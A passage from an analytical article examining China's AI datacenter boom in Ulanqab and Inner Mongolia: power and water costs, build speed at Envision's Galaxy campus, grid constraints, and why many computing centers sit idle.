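Ulanqab's datacenter industry is older than EDWC. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Huawei came in 2013 and that Apple signed an agreement for a datacenter in 2018. Alibaba also began building before the policy existed. In Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026), Alibaba Cloud manager Wang Chaoyang dates the surge in demand to late 2023, when the company ran out of capacity in the city. That was almost two years after EDWC began and about a year after ChatGPT's release.

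Operating and planned capacity together reached 12.5 GW by June 2026, about ten times the capacity online in 2025. DeepSeek's planned 1 GW datacenter alone would nearly double the 2025 figure. The Star names Z.AI, another Chinese model developer, among the companies building at that scale in the area. ByteDance is reportedly in talks over several times that capacity.

EDWC can't be the main reason for this, because Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia have the same hub status and no city there is known to have attracted as many large AI projects. But Irene and Nick draw too sharp a line between policy and market logic. Analysys Mason found in 2020 that internet companies were regularly ordering datacenters in satellite cities such as Zhangjiakou, partly because land was cheaper and power more plentiful, and partly because governments had restricted building in the big cities. A company that moves to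 Ulanqab because it can't get an energy quota in Shanghai is responding to market conditions that the government helped create.

Most likely, AI demand determined when companies expanded, and restrictions in the east pushed them out of the biggest cities. EDWC then made Inner Mongolia easier to choose through network links and official support. Nobody can observe what would have happened without EDWC, but in Ulanqab it was probably the least important of the three factors.

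### How much cheap, cold sites save

Electricity in Ulanqab costs around 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). The cloud provider UCloud told Zhang that it pays about 0.32 yuan.

Irene and Nick think the energy advantage is overblown. The NDRC justified EDWC partly by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a datacenter's operating costs, but operating costs exclude the chips and the building, which cost far more. Irene and Nick cite a colleague's estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW datacenter over three years.

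That estimate is plausible, but a small share of total cost can still decide where a company builds. Chips cost the same in Ulanqab as in Shanghai, so they don't affect the choice. Suppose a 1 GW datacenter uses 8.8 TWh a year, as Caixin Global reports, and power in Ulanqab is 0.2 yuan per kWh cheaper than at the alternative site. The company would save about 1.8 billion yuan a year, or 9% of the 20 billion yuan that a gigawatt of buildings would cost at GDS's prices.

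Alibaba's Wang gives a much larger saving of 5 billion yuan a year for 1 GW. For the electricity price alone to explain that, power at the alternative site would have to cost about 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour, nearly three times the price in Ulanqab. Wang may have compared the city with a very expensive location or included savings on cooling.

Cooling does cost less there. Ulanqab's average summer temperature is 18.8°C, and datacenters can use outdoor air for nearly ten months of the year, according to People's Daily Online's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms into an AI computing hub* (2026). The article says that this cuts energy consumption by an estimated 30%, which probably refers to the electricity used for cooling. It can't refer to a datacenter's total consumption, because at the national average PUE of 1.42, cooling and all other overheads together use just under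 30% of the electricity, and no datacenter eliminates them completely. Going from 1.42 to the 1.15 typical of Ulanqab would save 19% of the total.

Irene and Nick also doubt that remote hubs can find enough technicians, citing a 2021 report that found 87.5% of China's datacenter workers in north, east and south China. This worry is reasonable for Gansu or Guizhou. However, Chinese statistics normally count Inner Mongolia as part of north China, so the figure doesn't show a shortage in Ulanqab.

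### Which work can move

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through optical fiber, so a signal needs at least 1.75 milliseconds to cover the 350 km between Ulanqab and Beijing, or 3.5 milliseconds for a round trip. People's Daily Online reports a delay of 2.1 milliseconds, other Chinese reports give 4 or 4.2, and Xinhua says "under 5". These figures are consistent if the lowest is for a one-way trip and the others are for a round trip.

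Training an AI model can tolerate much longer delays than this. The developer sends the data to the datacenter, the chips work on it for weeks or months, and the finished model comes back. The chips exchange results constantly during training, so they have to be close to one another, but their distance from the developer's office hardly matters. This is why AI demand favors places like Ulanqab. A training cluster needs hundreds of megawatts on one site, which is hard to find near Shanghai, and it gains little from being there.

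Serving a finished model, known as inference, varies more in how quickly it needs to respond. A chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer, so a user in Beijing won't notice 4 extra milliseconds. A round trip to a hub 2,000 km away by cable would add only about 20 milliseconds, plus some delay in network equipment. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* reports that some inference has moved inland with training, while companies are putting work that needs an immediate response in the east.

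Distance can slow ordinary business software more than it slows a chatbot. If a program in a western datacenter makes 1,000 requests, one after another, to a database in an eastern office, a 20-millisecond round trip adds 20 seconds. Between Ulanqab and Beijing, the delay would total about 4 seconds. Irene and Nick cite a March 2026 report in Communications Weekly, a ministry-owned newspaper, that many eastern companies were reluctant to move their computing west because of delay.

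Driverless cars can need datacenters in both eastern and western China. The Star lists autonomous driving among the tasks that eastern cities should handle, because a distant computer would respond too slowly. People's Daily Online lists autonomous driving research among the work already done in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. Both can be right, since a carmaker can use recorded trips to train its driving software in Inner Mongolia and then run the software in or near the car.

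The region's large sites seem to do mostly work that can be done at a distance. Besides VNET's Ulanqab campus, they include Huawei's campus at Horinger, where Cottier and Bye found servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

### Water

Ulanqab has 484 cubic meters of water per resident, less than a quarter of the national average. In June 2023, a drought left hundreds of thousands of farm animals short of water and nearly 10,000 people temporarily without it. These figures come from 虎嗅网's opinion article *在乌兰察布，89个数据中心跟羊抢水喝* ("In Ulanqab, 89 datacenters are competing with sheep for water", 2026). Shangdu, a county in Ulanqab, has sealed 2,008 wells since 2020 to reduce groundwater pumping by about 20 million cubic meters a year. In March 2026, the regional government began a campaign against illegal water use, including by industry.

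Datacenters use water mainly for evaporative cooling, in which water sprayed on pipes carries heat away as it evaporates. This saves electricity, but Alibaba reports that its evaporatively cooled datacenters use 1.799 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.205 liters for air-cooled ones.

Those rates allow a rough estimate for the whole city. Ulanqab's datacenters used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, or 8 TWh a year at that pace, of which about 7 TWh went to the servers. They would consume 12.5 million cubic meters of water a year if they all used evaporative cooling, and 1.4 million if they all used air cooling. The city has around 820 million cubic meters of water resources in total, based on 484 cubic meters for each of its roughly 1.7 million people. Datacenters therefore use at most 1.5% of the city's water, and probably less because they can cool without evaporation in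 winter.

Planned projects could use much more water. People's Daily Online reports that developers have signed agreements for more than 7 million standard racks in Ulanqab. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 7 million racks come to 17.5 GW. At 60% load, they would need about 165 million cubic meters of water a year with evaporative cooling, a fifth of the city's water. With air cooling, they would need about 19 million, roughly what Shangdu saves by keeping its wells shut. The choice of cooling therefore affects water use more than whether developers build every project.

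UCloud told Zhang that it uses air-cooled chillers in Ulanqab and relies less on cooling towers as a result. But outsiders can't tell how common this is, because companies publish little about water. According to 虎嗅网, Tencent reported using more than 12 million tonnes in 2025 without saying how much came from dry regions, and Huawei doesn't publish a standard environmental report. Chinese law gives residents' needs priority over industry, but the article's author doubts that local officials will follow it when a gigawatt datacenter brings in far more tax than several thousand herding families.

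### Land and power

Ulanqab has plenty of land overall. The city covers 54,500 square kilometers, and 虎嗅网 estimates that a gigawatt campus needs several thousand mu. At 5,000 mu (about 3.3 square kilometers) per gigawatt, even 17.5 GW would take up around 0.1% of the city's area.

Cottier and Bye found satellite evidence that villages in Horinger New Area had been demolished to make way for datacenters. In Ulanqab, datacenters are replacing farms and grazing land, according to the television report *From potato farms to data centres* (Lee, 2026), which also describes concern about water and livelihoods.

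Tan and colleagues write that Inner Mongolia faces no backlash of the kind seen in Texas. Residents may well welcome the work. People in Guizhou told the news agency AFP that datacenters had brought a better road and two universities. But AFP's report, published in The Star as *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026), also notes that the authorities tightly control dissent. The absence of protest is poor evidence that people don't object.

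Power may limit construction before land does. At 60% load and a PUE of 1.15, the 17.5 GW of signed projects would use about 106 TWh a year, well above the 81 TWh that the city's power plants generated in 2025.

Ulanqab has 20.7 GW of wind and solar capacity, but turbines and panels produce their full output only some of the time. Centrin Data expects to use 848 million kilowatt-hours a year from its 300 MW of wind and solar power, an average of 97 MW, or about a third of the maximum. At the same rate, all the city's wind and solar farms would generate about 58 TWh a year, while the 80% rule would require the signed projects to get 85 TWh from renewable sources. The projects would have to buy certificates from elsewhere, or developers would have to build many more wind and solar farms.

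Developers also need power lines. In parts of China, grid connections already take longer to build than the datacenters they serve, according to The Star. A direct line like Centrin's avoids some of the wait, but it requires a suitable wind or solar site nearby, and the datacenter still needs the public grid when there is too little wind and sun.

### What developers have built so far

According to Zhang, Ulanqab had 720,000 racks by late October 2026, and 460,000 of them were operating. If these are standard racks, the city has 1.8 GW of finished capacity, with 1.15 GW in operation. Electricity use roughly supports this, since consumption of 4 TWh in half a year implies that the servers drew about 0.8 GW on average, or 70% of what the operating racks could supply.

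Developers have finished only about a tenth of the 7 million racks they have signed for. Another 22 of the 109 signed projects are under construction. If those are average in size, they will add about 3.5 GW, which would still leave more than two-thirds of the signed capacity with no construction started.

Ulanqab has 190 of Inner Mongolia's 363 exaflops of computing power. If the region's other datacenters have as many racks per exaflop as Ulanqab's, Inner Mongolia has about 3.4 GW of finished capacity, compared with the 25 GW that Tan and colleagues say developers have announced. The finished capacity could be higher, because older datacenters with slower chips need more racks for the same computing power.

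The total value of investment agreements is a poor guide to what developers will build. In August 2026, companies signed agreements for computing projects in Inner Mongolia worth 186 billion yuan, according to The Next Web. That would pay for more than 9 GW of buildings at GDS's cost per megawatt. If the money also had to cover AI chips, it would pay for only about 0.7 GW, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for VNET's campus.

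In November, Tan and colleagues promised a report on how power, land and water limit datacenter development in Inner Mongolia. SemiAnalysis doesn't seem to have published it by early December. A useful version would separate the 25 GW into projects with power and water permits and those with only a signed agreement.

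## How does China build a 100 MW datacenter in under a year?

Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW datacenters in under 12 months, and attribute this to ample power, plentiful labor and a lack of public protest. The pace is recent. Yicai's *智算中心上演交付竞赛，算电协同迎来双向基建大考* (2026) reports that Yu Junxiang of Huawei's datacenter power business told an industry conference that year that delivery usually takes 10 to 12 months or less, down from 18 the year before. Many of the buildings in SemiAnalysis's database therefore probably took more than a year.

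Builders hurry because AI chips lose value while they sit unused. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for VNET's Ulanqab campus, the computing equipment for 100 MW costs around $3.4 billion. If it lasts three years, as ChinaTalk assumes for AI chips, it loses about $95 million in value every month. If the landlord finishes the building three months after the chips arrive, the tenant could lose nearly as much as the building cost.

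### The stages of a build

A developer first needs approval and land. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, contrasts China's central planning with local fights in the United States, where Digital Gateway, a planned QTS campus in Virginia, was cancelled. China's advantage at this stage could save years on a contested project, but Everlyn and colleagues don't quantify it in the free part of their report. China's new requirement for national approval of large projects could reduce that saving.

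The grid connection comes next and is often the slowest step. Yang Kun, a manager at Envision's battery affiliate, told Yicai that a datacenter should take six to nine months to build once its design is final. He said a conventional power connection often takes 12 to 24 months, including the grid company's approvals. If the connection takes 18 months and construction takes nine, the developer has to apply for power nine months before construction starts for both to finish together. A build time of under a year therefore usually leaves out part of the wait for power.

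Shell construction (the frame, walls and roof) is easier to compare. When crews pour concrete on site, each section has to reach about 75% of its design strength before they can pour the next one on top. Factory-made frames and panels avoid that wait. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a two-story building in Ashburn, Virginia, that took 18 to 20 months even with factory-made concrete panels. QTS used a simpler steel design in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and had a much larger building delivered in about 11 months.

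Power and cooling equipment takes up much of the remaining time. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a conventional US hall takes 16.7 months to be ready for servers, including 5.5 months to install mechanical and electrical equipment. Power rooms wired at the factory cut the total to about 13 months.

China Mobile used this approach for an expansion in Hohhot that passed its completion inspection after 211 days of construction. Factory workers assembled computing, cooling and backup-power units while crews prepared the foundations, according to China Daily's *Modular builds back AI infrastructure* (2026). Before the handover, teams simulated power outages and cooling failures to check that the backup systems worked.

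Working in parallel saves time only if everything arrives in the right order. Qiu Qian, a vice president at Centrin Data, told the conference that the company has to coordinate the production, delivery and lifting of its container-like units, which are 8 to 14 meters long. A shortage of stainless-steel pipes for liquid cooling can delay the whole project.

Labor is a clearer Chinese advantage. Electricians account for 30% to 40% of the working hours on a US datacenter, and Bontigui and colleagues expect a shortage of them from 2027. The developer Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract workers to Abilene, Texas, where its campus for OpenAI's Stargate program needed more than 9,000 people at peak. In Ulanqab, dozens of tower cranes operate through the night, according to Caixin's *乌兰察布的牛群在算力中心间穿行* (2026).

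The published build times start and stop at different points:

| Project | IT capacity | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy, first phase (Ulanqab) | 120 MW | To "delivery" in August 2026; start not given | Under 12 months |
| China Mobile expansion (Hohhot) | Not given | Construction to completion inspection | 7 months |
| VNET Bayin, building 1 (Ulanqab) | 38 MW | Land clearing to operation | About 15 months |
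| Stargate, building 1 (Abilene) | 103 MW | Land clearing to operation | About 16 months |
| QTS (Cedar Rapids) | 420 MW | Groundbreaking to delivery of the building | About 11 months |

The fairest comparison is between VNET and Stargate, because Epoch AI timed both from land clearing to operation. Stargate's Texas building took only about a month longer than VNET's and has almost three times the capacity. The 10 to 12 months that Yu described is roughly five to ten months shorter than a conventional US build, which takes 17 to 20 months. China may be no faster than the fastest US projects, although QTS's 11 months may not include all the power and cooling equipment.

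### The Galaxy campus

SemiAnalysis's main example of Chinese speed is Galaxy, Envision's campus in Ulanqab. Envision entered the datacenter business from energy and has more than 100 GW of wind turbines installed worldwide. In Chifeng, another city in Inner Mongolia, it built a 2 GW wind, solar and battery system with no grid connection to supply an ammonia plant. A small trial datacenter runs on the same system. Tan and colleagues describe Galaxy as a larger application of the idea. Galaxy also gives Envision a customer for its own electricity and equipment, which helps offset the low returns on datacenters themselves.

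Galaxy's four phases would provide up to 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027. Envision is building all of them to suit two internet companies, so it has tenants before construction starts and can design the halls for their servers. According to *远景科技乌兰察布超级算力枢纽投产，总规划电力容量2GW* (陆, 2026), the campus will mainly serve leading technology and AI companies that use Chinese-made chips.

The first phase is a single datacenter building of about 120,000 square meters with 120 MW of IT capacity. Envision designed the building's low-voltage power modules, manufactured the batteries and helped design the prefabricated substation. It also builds the wind farms and a dedicated power line. The wind power comes from more than 100 km away, according to China Securities Journal's *远景乌兰察布星河基地* (2026), and Envision plans to get 80% of the campus's electricity through direct connections to renewable sources.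 The building still has backup diesel generators, which Caixin photographed in their containers.

Published figures for Galaxy's planned power capacity vary. 陆 gave 2 GW in August, and Jiemian's *远景：全球首套800V SST高压直流系统实现AI数据中心商业化运行* (2026) gave 3 GW in November. Tan and colleagues use 3 GW for all of Envision's planned datacenters in Inner Mongolia, of which Galaxy is the first.

Envision also advertises room for a million AI chips with a combined million petaflops. At one petaflop each, the chips would be roughly equivalent to H100s and need about 1.8 GW in total at the density of VNET's campus. The larger plans could supply that much power, but an 800 MW campus could not. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) attributes the million-chip capacity to the first building, which is certainly too small for it.

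The delivery date is also uncertain. Envision announced on 6 August that Galaxy had started operating, and Tan and colleagues count the first 120 MW as delivered that month, within a year. But Caixin reported that the contractor was still finishing and testing the first phase on 24 October. Two days later, an Envision manager told a China Securities Journal reporter that the company had only recently handed it over to the customer.

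If delivery means handing over a finished building, Envision probably delivered the 120 MW in October. Even by this stricter definition, the job took less than a year if work began in November 2025, but more than 14 months if it began that August.

Envision has until the end of 2027 to finish the other 680 MW, more than five times as much as the first phase. Workers were already building the rest of the campus in September, so the company could meet that deadline, but only by constructing several buildings at once.

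### A fifth of what?

Tan and colleagues put the cost of Galaxy's first phase at a fifth of US costs. The free part of their report doesn't give either cost or list what it covers. Caixin reports a total investment of 3 billion yuan, covering the datacenter building, an operations building and a 220-kilovolt substation. That is 25 million yuan, or about $3.7 million, per megawatt. If SemiAnalysis used the same figure, its US benchmark would be around $19 million per megawatt.

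The investment can't include the tenant's AI chips, which would cost several times as much. Caixin doesn't list the wind farms or the long power line either. Envision may have supplied its own batteries and power equipment at cost, while a US developer would pay the manufacturer's profit. If the US benchmark included on-site power generation and the Galaxy figure excluded the wind farms, the comparison would make Galaxy look cheaper than it is.

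Still, $3.7 million per megawatt is believable for China, since it is a little more than GDS and ByteDance expect to pay for their new sites. ChinaTalk gives a higher range of $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt. At $6 million, Chinese construction would cost about a third of the same US benchmark instead of a fifth.

Low wages can't explain the whole difference. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that Vertiv, one supplier of power and cooling equipment, has historically sold about $3.5 million of equipment per megawatt of a project. That is almost as much as Envision's entire first phase cost per megawatt. Even with free labor, a US developer paying those prices would struggle to match Galaxy's cost, so Chinese equipment must also be much cheaper.

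The percentage saving is smaller for a complete AI datacenter. If computing equipment cost $34 million per megawatt in both countries, the total per megawatt would be $53 million in the US and about $38 million at Galaxy, a difference of less than 30%. Epoch AI estimates about $38 million per megawatt for both VNET's campus and Stargate in Abilene, but it probably applies similar standard costs to both, so its estimates don't help to test this comparison.

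### From 10,000 volts to the rack

Servers run on direct current (DC), which flows one way, but the grid supplies alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. In a conventional datacenter, a transformer first lowers the grid's 10,000 volts to a few hundred. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which usually converts it to DC to charge the backup batteries and then back to AC. Finally, a rectifier in or near the server converts it to DC again. Each conversion wastes some electricity as heat.

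Envision has replaced this chain in one 5 MW hall at Galaxy. A solid-state transformer uses fast electronic switches to do the work in a single unit:

1. It takes in 10,000-volt AC and converts it to DC.
2. The switches turn the DC into AC that alternates thousands of times a second. At that speed, a much smaller transformer can lower the voltage.
3. A second set of switches converts the output to 800-volt DC, which goes to the racks.

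Smaller converters at the racks then reduce the 800 volts to what the chips need. Batteries on the DC side provide a few minutes of backup and cover sudden changes in demand. Covering those changes matters for AI because a training cluster's power use can fall to a quarter of normal while it prepares data and then jump back to full, a Siemens manager told Yicai.

The high voltage reduces the current, which allows thinner copper cables. A 200-kilowatt rack needs about 3,700 amps at 54 volts, the usual level for distributing power inside a rack, but only 250 amps at 800 volts. Nvidia considers 200 kilowatts roughly the limit for 54 volts and plans to support 1-megawatt racks at 800 volts from 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (2026).

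Yang says the system is more than 98.5% efficient. An executive at Castrol, which sells cooling fluids, told the conference that each conversion in a conventional system loses about 5%. Three such steps would waste about 14% of the electricity, compared with less than 1.5% at Galaxy. The 5% figure is probably too high, though, since datacenters in Ulanqab typically draw only 15% more power than their servers use, and most of that extra should go to cooling. EconoTimes notes that Envision hasn't published measured savings or disclosed how much computing the system supports.

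China has used DC in datacenters for much longer than the US. China Telecom tested 240-volt systems in 2007, and Alibaba introduced its own design in 2018. Tan and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the Chinese datacenters built in the past decade run on DC, while 97% of US datacenters still use AC backup systems. But the 800-volt hall is only 4% of Galaxy's first phase, so it can't explain why Envision built the phase quickly or cheaply.

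### One loop of water

Galaxy's cooling design may have saved more time, because Tan and colleagues describe it as a feature of the campus that is common in Inner Mongolia. Datacenters often cool servers in two ways. In liquid-cooled servers, water or another fluid flows through metal plates on the chips. In air-cooled servers, fans blow air over the parts, and coils of cold water then cool the warmed air. That water usually comes from a central chiller plant, which works like a large refrigerator and uses a lot of electricity.

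At Galaxy, both kinds of server share one water loop, and there is no central chiller plant. The water picks up heat in the halls, loses it to the outdoor air and returns. Liquid-cooled chips can use warm water. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin systems can run on water at 45°C without chillers, and outdoor air can cool water to that temperature even in summer.

Air-cooled equipment is harder to serve this way because it needs cooler water. Most US datacenters keep a chiller plant to cool it and to let the operator change the mix of liquid- and air-cooled servers later. Ulanqab's climate reduces the problem for most of the year. On the hottest days, Galaxy may use small cooling units near the equipment that needs them instead of a central plant. Tan and colleagues write that the design keeps much of the flexibility of a chiller plant, but they leave the details to the paid part of their article.

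Leaving out the central plant presumably saves construction time as well as electricity, because the builder has one less large system to buy, install and test. The same design would save less in a hot, humid place such as Guangdong.

### Modular, but rarely fully modular

In September, Everlyn and colleagues called modular datacenters the "standard playbook" in China. In November, Tan and colleagues wrote that Chinese builders "rarely take a fully modular approach", because they have so many workers. They cited the September report for this claim, so they evidently saw no contradiction.

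Bontigui and colleagues distinguish prefabrication from modules. Prefabrication means making any part of the building elsewhere, even a single wall panel. A module is a complete unit, such as a wired power room, that workers bolt into place. A developer can use modules in an otherwise ordinary building or assemble almost the whole datacenter from them. The September report probably meant that Chinese builders commonly use modules, and the November report that they seldom build a datacenter almost entirely from them.

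Galaxy fits this reading because Envision used power modules and a prefabricated substation but put them in and around one huge building. China Mobile's Hohhot expansion is closer to fully modular, since its two server buildings are made of factory-built units. Tencent's T-Block, which Envision used for the trial datacenter in Chifeng, is another example.

Combining on-site construction with factory-built parts makes economic sense where labor is cheap. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that modular construction in the US saves seven to nine months and about 8% of the cost per megawatt. Part of the saving comes from needing fewer scarce electricians on site. A Chinese developer can gain some of the same speed by hiring more people, and can reserve factory production for the parts that would otherwise delay the job.

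Some Chinese suppliers are trying to move more work into factories anyway. In June, state media announced what they called the world's first prefabricated computing-power hub, a modular power system meant to save construction time and land (Wang 2026, *China launches prefabricated power hub to speed data centers, cut costs*).

Modules no longer give China much of an advantage over the US. Everlyn and colleagues describe them as long established in China and only now being adopted at scale by American builders. Two months earlier, others at SemiAnalysis had already called modular construction the default way to build fast in the US and counted more than 1,000 sites using some form of modules or prefabrication.

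### Is power really plentiful?

Everlyn and colleagues describe China as "largely free of power constraints" and point to spending on the grid. The national grid companies invested 24% more from 2021 to 2025 than they had budgeted. Their plan for 2026 to 2030 raises investment by another 40%, to more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion). If the 40% is measured against actual spending, the companies invested about 3.6 trillion yuan from 2021 to 2025, against a budget of 2.9 trillion.

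This is strong evidence that China is expanding its grid quickly. However, the money is for the whole country, and datacenters used only about 1.2% of its electricity in 2025. A new long-distance line also doesn't help a developer who is waiting for approval of a local substation.

Reports of such waits became prominent in November. *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026), which focused on China Mobile, the country's largest telecom carrier, said substations were holding up new AI halls. It reported that a hall takes four to five months to build but approval for its substation takes about 18 months, and that only 13.6% of AI computing projects, by value, had been delivered or were running.

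Neither figure comes from China Mobile. The approval time comes from unnamed industry sources quoted by Shanghai Securities News. The 13.6% comes from CINNO Research's count of 729 billion yuan of AI computing projects in the third quarter, which included more than China Mobile's. CINNO classed another 71.6% as planned or in preparation. Some of those projects may be waiting for power, but others may lack money, chips or tenants, or may simply be new.

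China Mobile's general manager, Chen Yangfan, said in September that the company had signed more than 7 GW of AI datacenter capacity, according to National Business Daily's *中国移动总经理陈扬帆：适度超前建强算力基础设施 AIDC总签约规模超7GW* (2026). Its chairman, Chen Zhongyue, said in November that it had started three gigawatt-scale campuses this year and would start two more in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *2027年中国移动计划算力投资逾1000亿元* (2026). Neither that report nor another account of the speech mentions substations.

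The evidence doesn't show that China Mobile's projects are stuck waiting for substations. Its Hohhot expansion took seven months to build, so at least that project wasn't held up for long during construction. The fact that executives didn't mention delays in conference speeches is only weak evidence that there were none, because they rarely announce delays there.

The wider claim about slow grid connections is better supported. The 18 months reported by Shanghai Securities News falls within Yang's range of 12 to 24 months, and The Star also reported that connections in some places take longer than construction. Yang's employer sells equipment that helps datacenters rely less on the grid, so he has some reason to emphasize the problem, but developers should easily be able to tell if he exaggerates.

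Large AI datacenters can also strain a grid that has enough electricity overall. Measurements in northern Hebei showed that a single gigawatt-scale datacenter's demand can change by 10 MW almost instantly. If several are close together, the change could exceed 100 MW. The region gets more than 56% of its electricity from wind, solar and other new energy sources, so its grid company would have to balance these changes in demand as well as changes in supply caused by the weather. A researcher at the company told Yicai that both datacenters and the grid would need more investment at first, and that there was no quick way to lower costs.

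Few developers can avoid the wait by building their own wind farms and power lines, as Envision did. By the end of September, Chinese authorities had approved only 12 projects to connect computing facilities directly to renewable power, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026). Caixin's *数据中心绿电直连加速探索 远景乌兰察布一期项目交付* (2026) reports that many obstacles still prevent wider use.

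The problem could grow quickly, because the National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 TWh of electricity in 2030. That is about 6% of the national total and nearly three times what Rystad and the IEA project for datacenters, though the administration may be counting more kinds of facility. If its forecast is right, computing will draw an average of 91 GW, compared with the 14 GW that Rystad's figures imply for datacenters in 2025. Since a grid connection can take two years, developers would have to apply for most of that extra power by the end of 2028.

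## How can datacenters stand empty while AI companies run short?

China's computing shortage and its idle capacity are mostly in different places. Large cloud companies can't get enough large clusters of good AI chips, while many small AI centers and older datacenter halls lack customers. Reports of "empty" datacenters also mix up several measures.

### Four kinds of emptiness

Some datacenter space has no tenant, which is vacancy in the strict sense. A tenant may also have leased racks but not yet installed servers in them. Installed chips may sit idle, and chips in use may run far below their top speed, usually because they are waiting for data from other chips.

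Science and Technology Daily reported on an AI center in western China with about 1,000 chips. Servers filled less than half of its racks and were in use less than 30% of the time, and the center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. The commentary account 心智观察所 (2026) retells the case in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生*. The table describes an imagined site with 100 racks. It rounds up the figures for racks filled and server use, and adds invented ones for leasing and efficiency.

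| Measure | At this site | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Space leased | Customers have taken 80 racks | 80% |
| Racks filled | 50 racks hold servers | 50% |
| Chips busy | Installed chips work 30% of the time | 30% |
| Chip efficiency | Working chips do 40% of the calculations they theoretically could | 40% |

The landlord could truthfully call this site 80% leased, but it does only 6% of the computing it could do in theory (the product of the last three scores). No real site gets near 100%, though. In its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025) considers 40% to 50% efficiency fairly good for clusters that train AI models.

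Even successful landlords have a lot of unfilled space. VNET had leased nearly all its wholesale capacity by mid-2026, but customers weren't yet using about a quarter of it. Sean says GDS takes 12 months to fill a hall. At that pace, a landlord that delivers 300 MW a year and fills each hall steadily will always have about 150 MW waiting for servers, so fast growth alone makes datacenters look emptier.

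### Where the national figures come from

According to 赛格大道, the National Data Administration counted more than 500 AI computing centers in use by June 2026, and almost 400 more under construction or planned. 心智观察所 had given "over 500" in July as the total including unfinished projects. The higher count is probably right, since the Yicai commentary *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026) also reports more than 500 already built. Neither count is a good measure of capacity, because a "center" can have a few hundred chips or tens of thousands.

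The most precise usage figure is 36.8%, which 赛格大道 attributes to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. China's AI centers could supply about 3.8 billion chip-hours (one chip available for one hour) in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion.

That figure can't cover the whole country. A chip that is available all year supplies 8,760 chip-hours, so about 434,000 chips would supply 3.8 billion. But the academy's report cites an IDC estimate that China's market for AI accelerators exceeded 2.7 million units in 2024 alone. And for 434,000 chips to provide the official mid-2025 total of 788 exaflops of AI computing, each would have to be almost twice as fast as an Nvidia H100. The statistic probably covers centers that sell computing time to others and leaves out most of the chips that companies such as ByteDance run for themselves.

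The other common figure, about 30%, comes from the AI research institute of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Inspur has little reason to exaggerate a glut, because customers with idle servers buy fewer new ones. Its figure may be lower than the academy's because it sampled different centers, or because it measured how hard the chips worked, while the academy counted the hours that customers took.

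Some commentators draw conclusions these numbers don't support. 赛格大道 writes that more than half of the 500 centers are vacant, but the national figure would be the same if every center had tenants and ran its chips 37% of the time. 郭 compares China's 36.8% with a North American vacancy rate of 1%, which measures unleased space rather than chip use.

### What became of the 80%

The best-known figure, which is older, is that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) takes it from an investigation by Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review, who cited Chinese news outlets. By 2024, developers had announced more than 500 projects and finished at least 150. In 2026, a JPMorgan report cited an estimate that up to 80% of China's datacenters might be idle. This is probably the same figure without the words "newly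 built", which would turn a claim about one group of recent projects into one about the whole industry.

The 2025 story was based on a real slump in demand for rented training chips. The new centers planned to rent chips to companies training their own large models. More than 140 companies had registered such models, but only about 10% of those companies were still active by the end of 2024. DeepSeek then released R1, a strong model that anyone could use for free, and more of the smaller developers gave up on training their own. Demand collapsed as hundreds of centers were about to open.

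Since then, demand for running finished models has grown enormously. Chinese users and programs processed about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in early 2024 and about 500 trillion a day in June 2026, a 5,000-fold increase, according to supercomputing conference figures reported in *从1000亿到500万亿* (李, 2026). State television's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (Xinwen Lianbo, 2026) gave a smaller increase of 1,400-fold in two years. Demand for chips grew much less than either figure, because the computing power needed to process a token varies between models and has fallen over time.

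新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) reports that China's AI computing capacity also grew, by 146% in the year to September. Even if the share in use had stayed the same, companies would be using about two and a half times as much computing as a year earlier. The 80% figure is therefore out of date as a description of demand, although many of the centers from that boom may still be struggling.

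### An industry built for small customers

SemiAnalysis traces the mismatch to the industry's history. For years before the AI boom, American developers had been building campuses of several hundred megawatts for a few very large tenants. Everlyn and colleagues write that China's industry, by contrast, was "built retail-first".

A retail hall might have 400 racks at 5 kilowatts each, or 2 megawatts in total. If AI racks draw 100 kilowatts each, the same power supply can run only 20 of them. The other 380 positions would have to stay empty, so the hall would look 95% empty while using all its electricity.

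Large clusters are even harder. At the density Epoch AI estimates for VNET's Ulanqab campus, 10,000 H100e need about 18 MW, or nine of these halls. The halls would have to be close together, and the landlord would have to move out any small customers still renting racks in them.

The shortage of AI computing doesn't fill the empty halls mainly because an old hall can cost a tenant more than it saves, even if the space is free. Based on the costs for GDS and VNET, 10 MW of new building costs about $30 million and the AI equipment in it about $340 million. If a free but badly laid-out hall makes the equipment 10% less productive, the tenant loses $34 million worth of computing to save $30 million on the building. The new hall would also outlast several generations of chips.

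### What officials count

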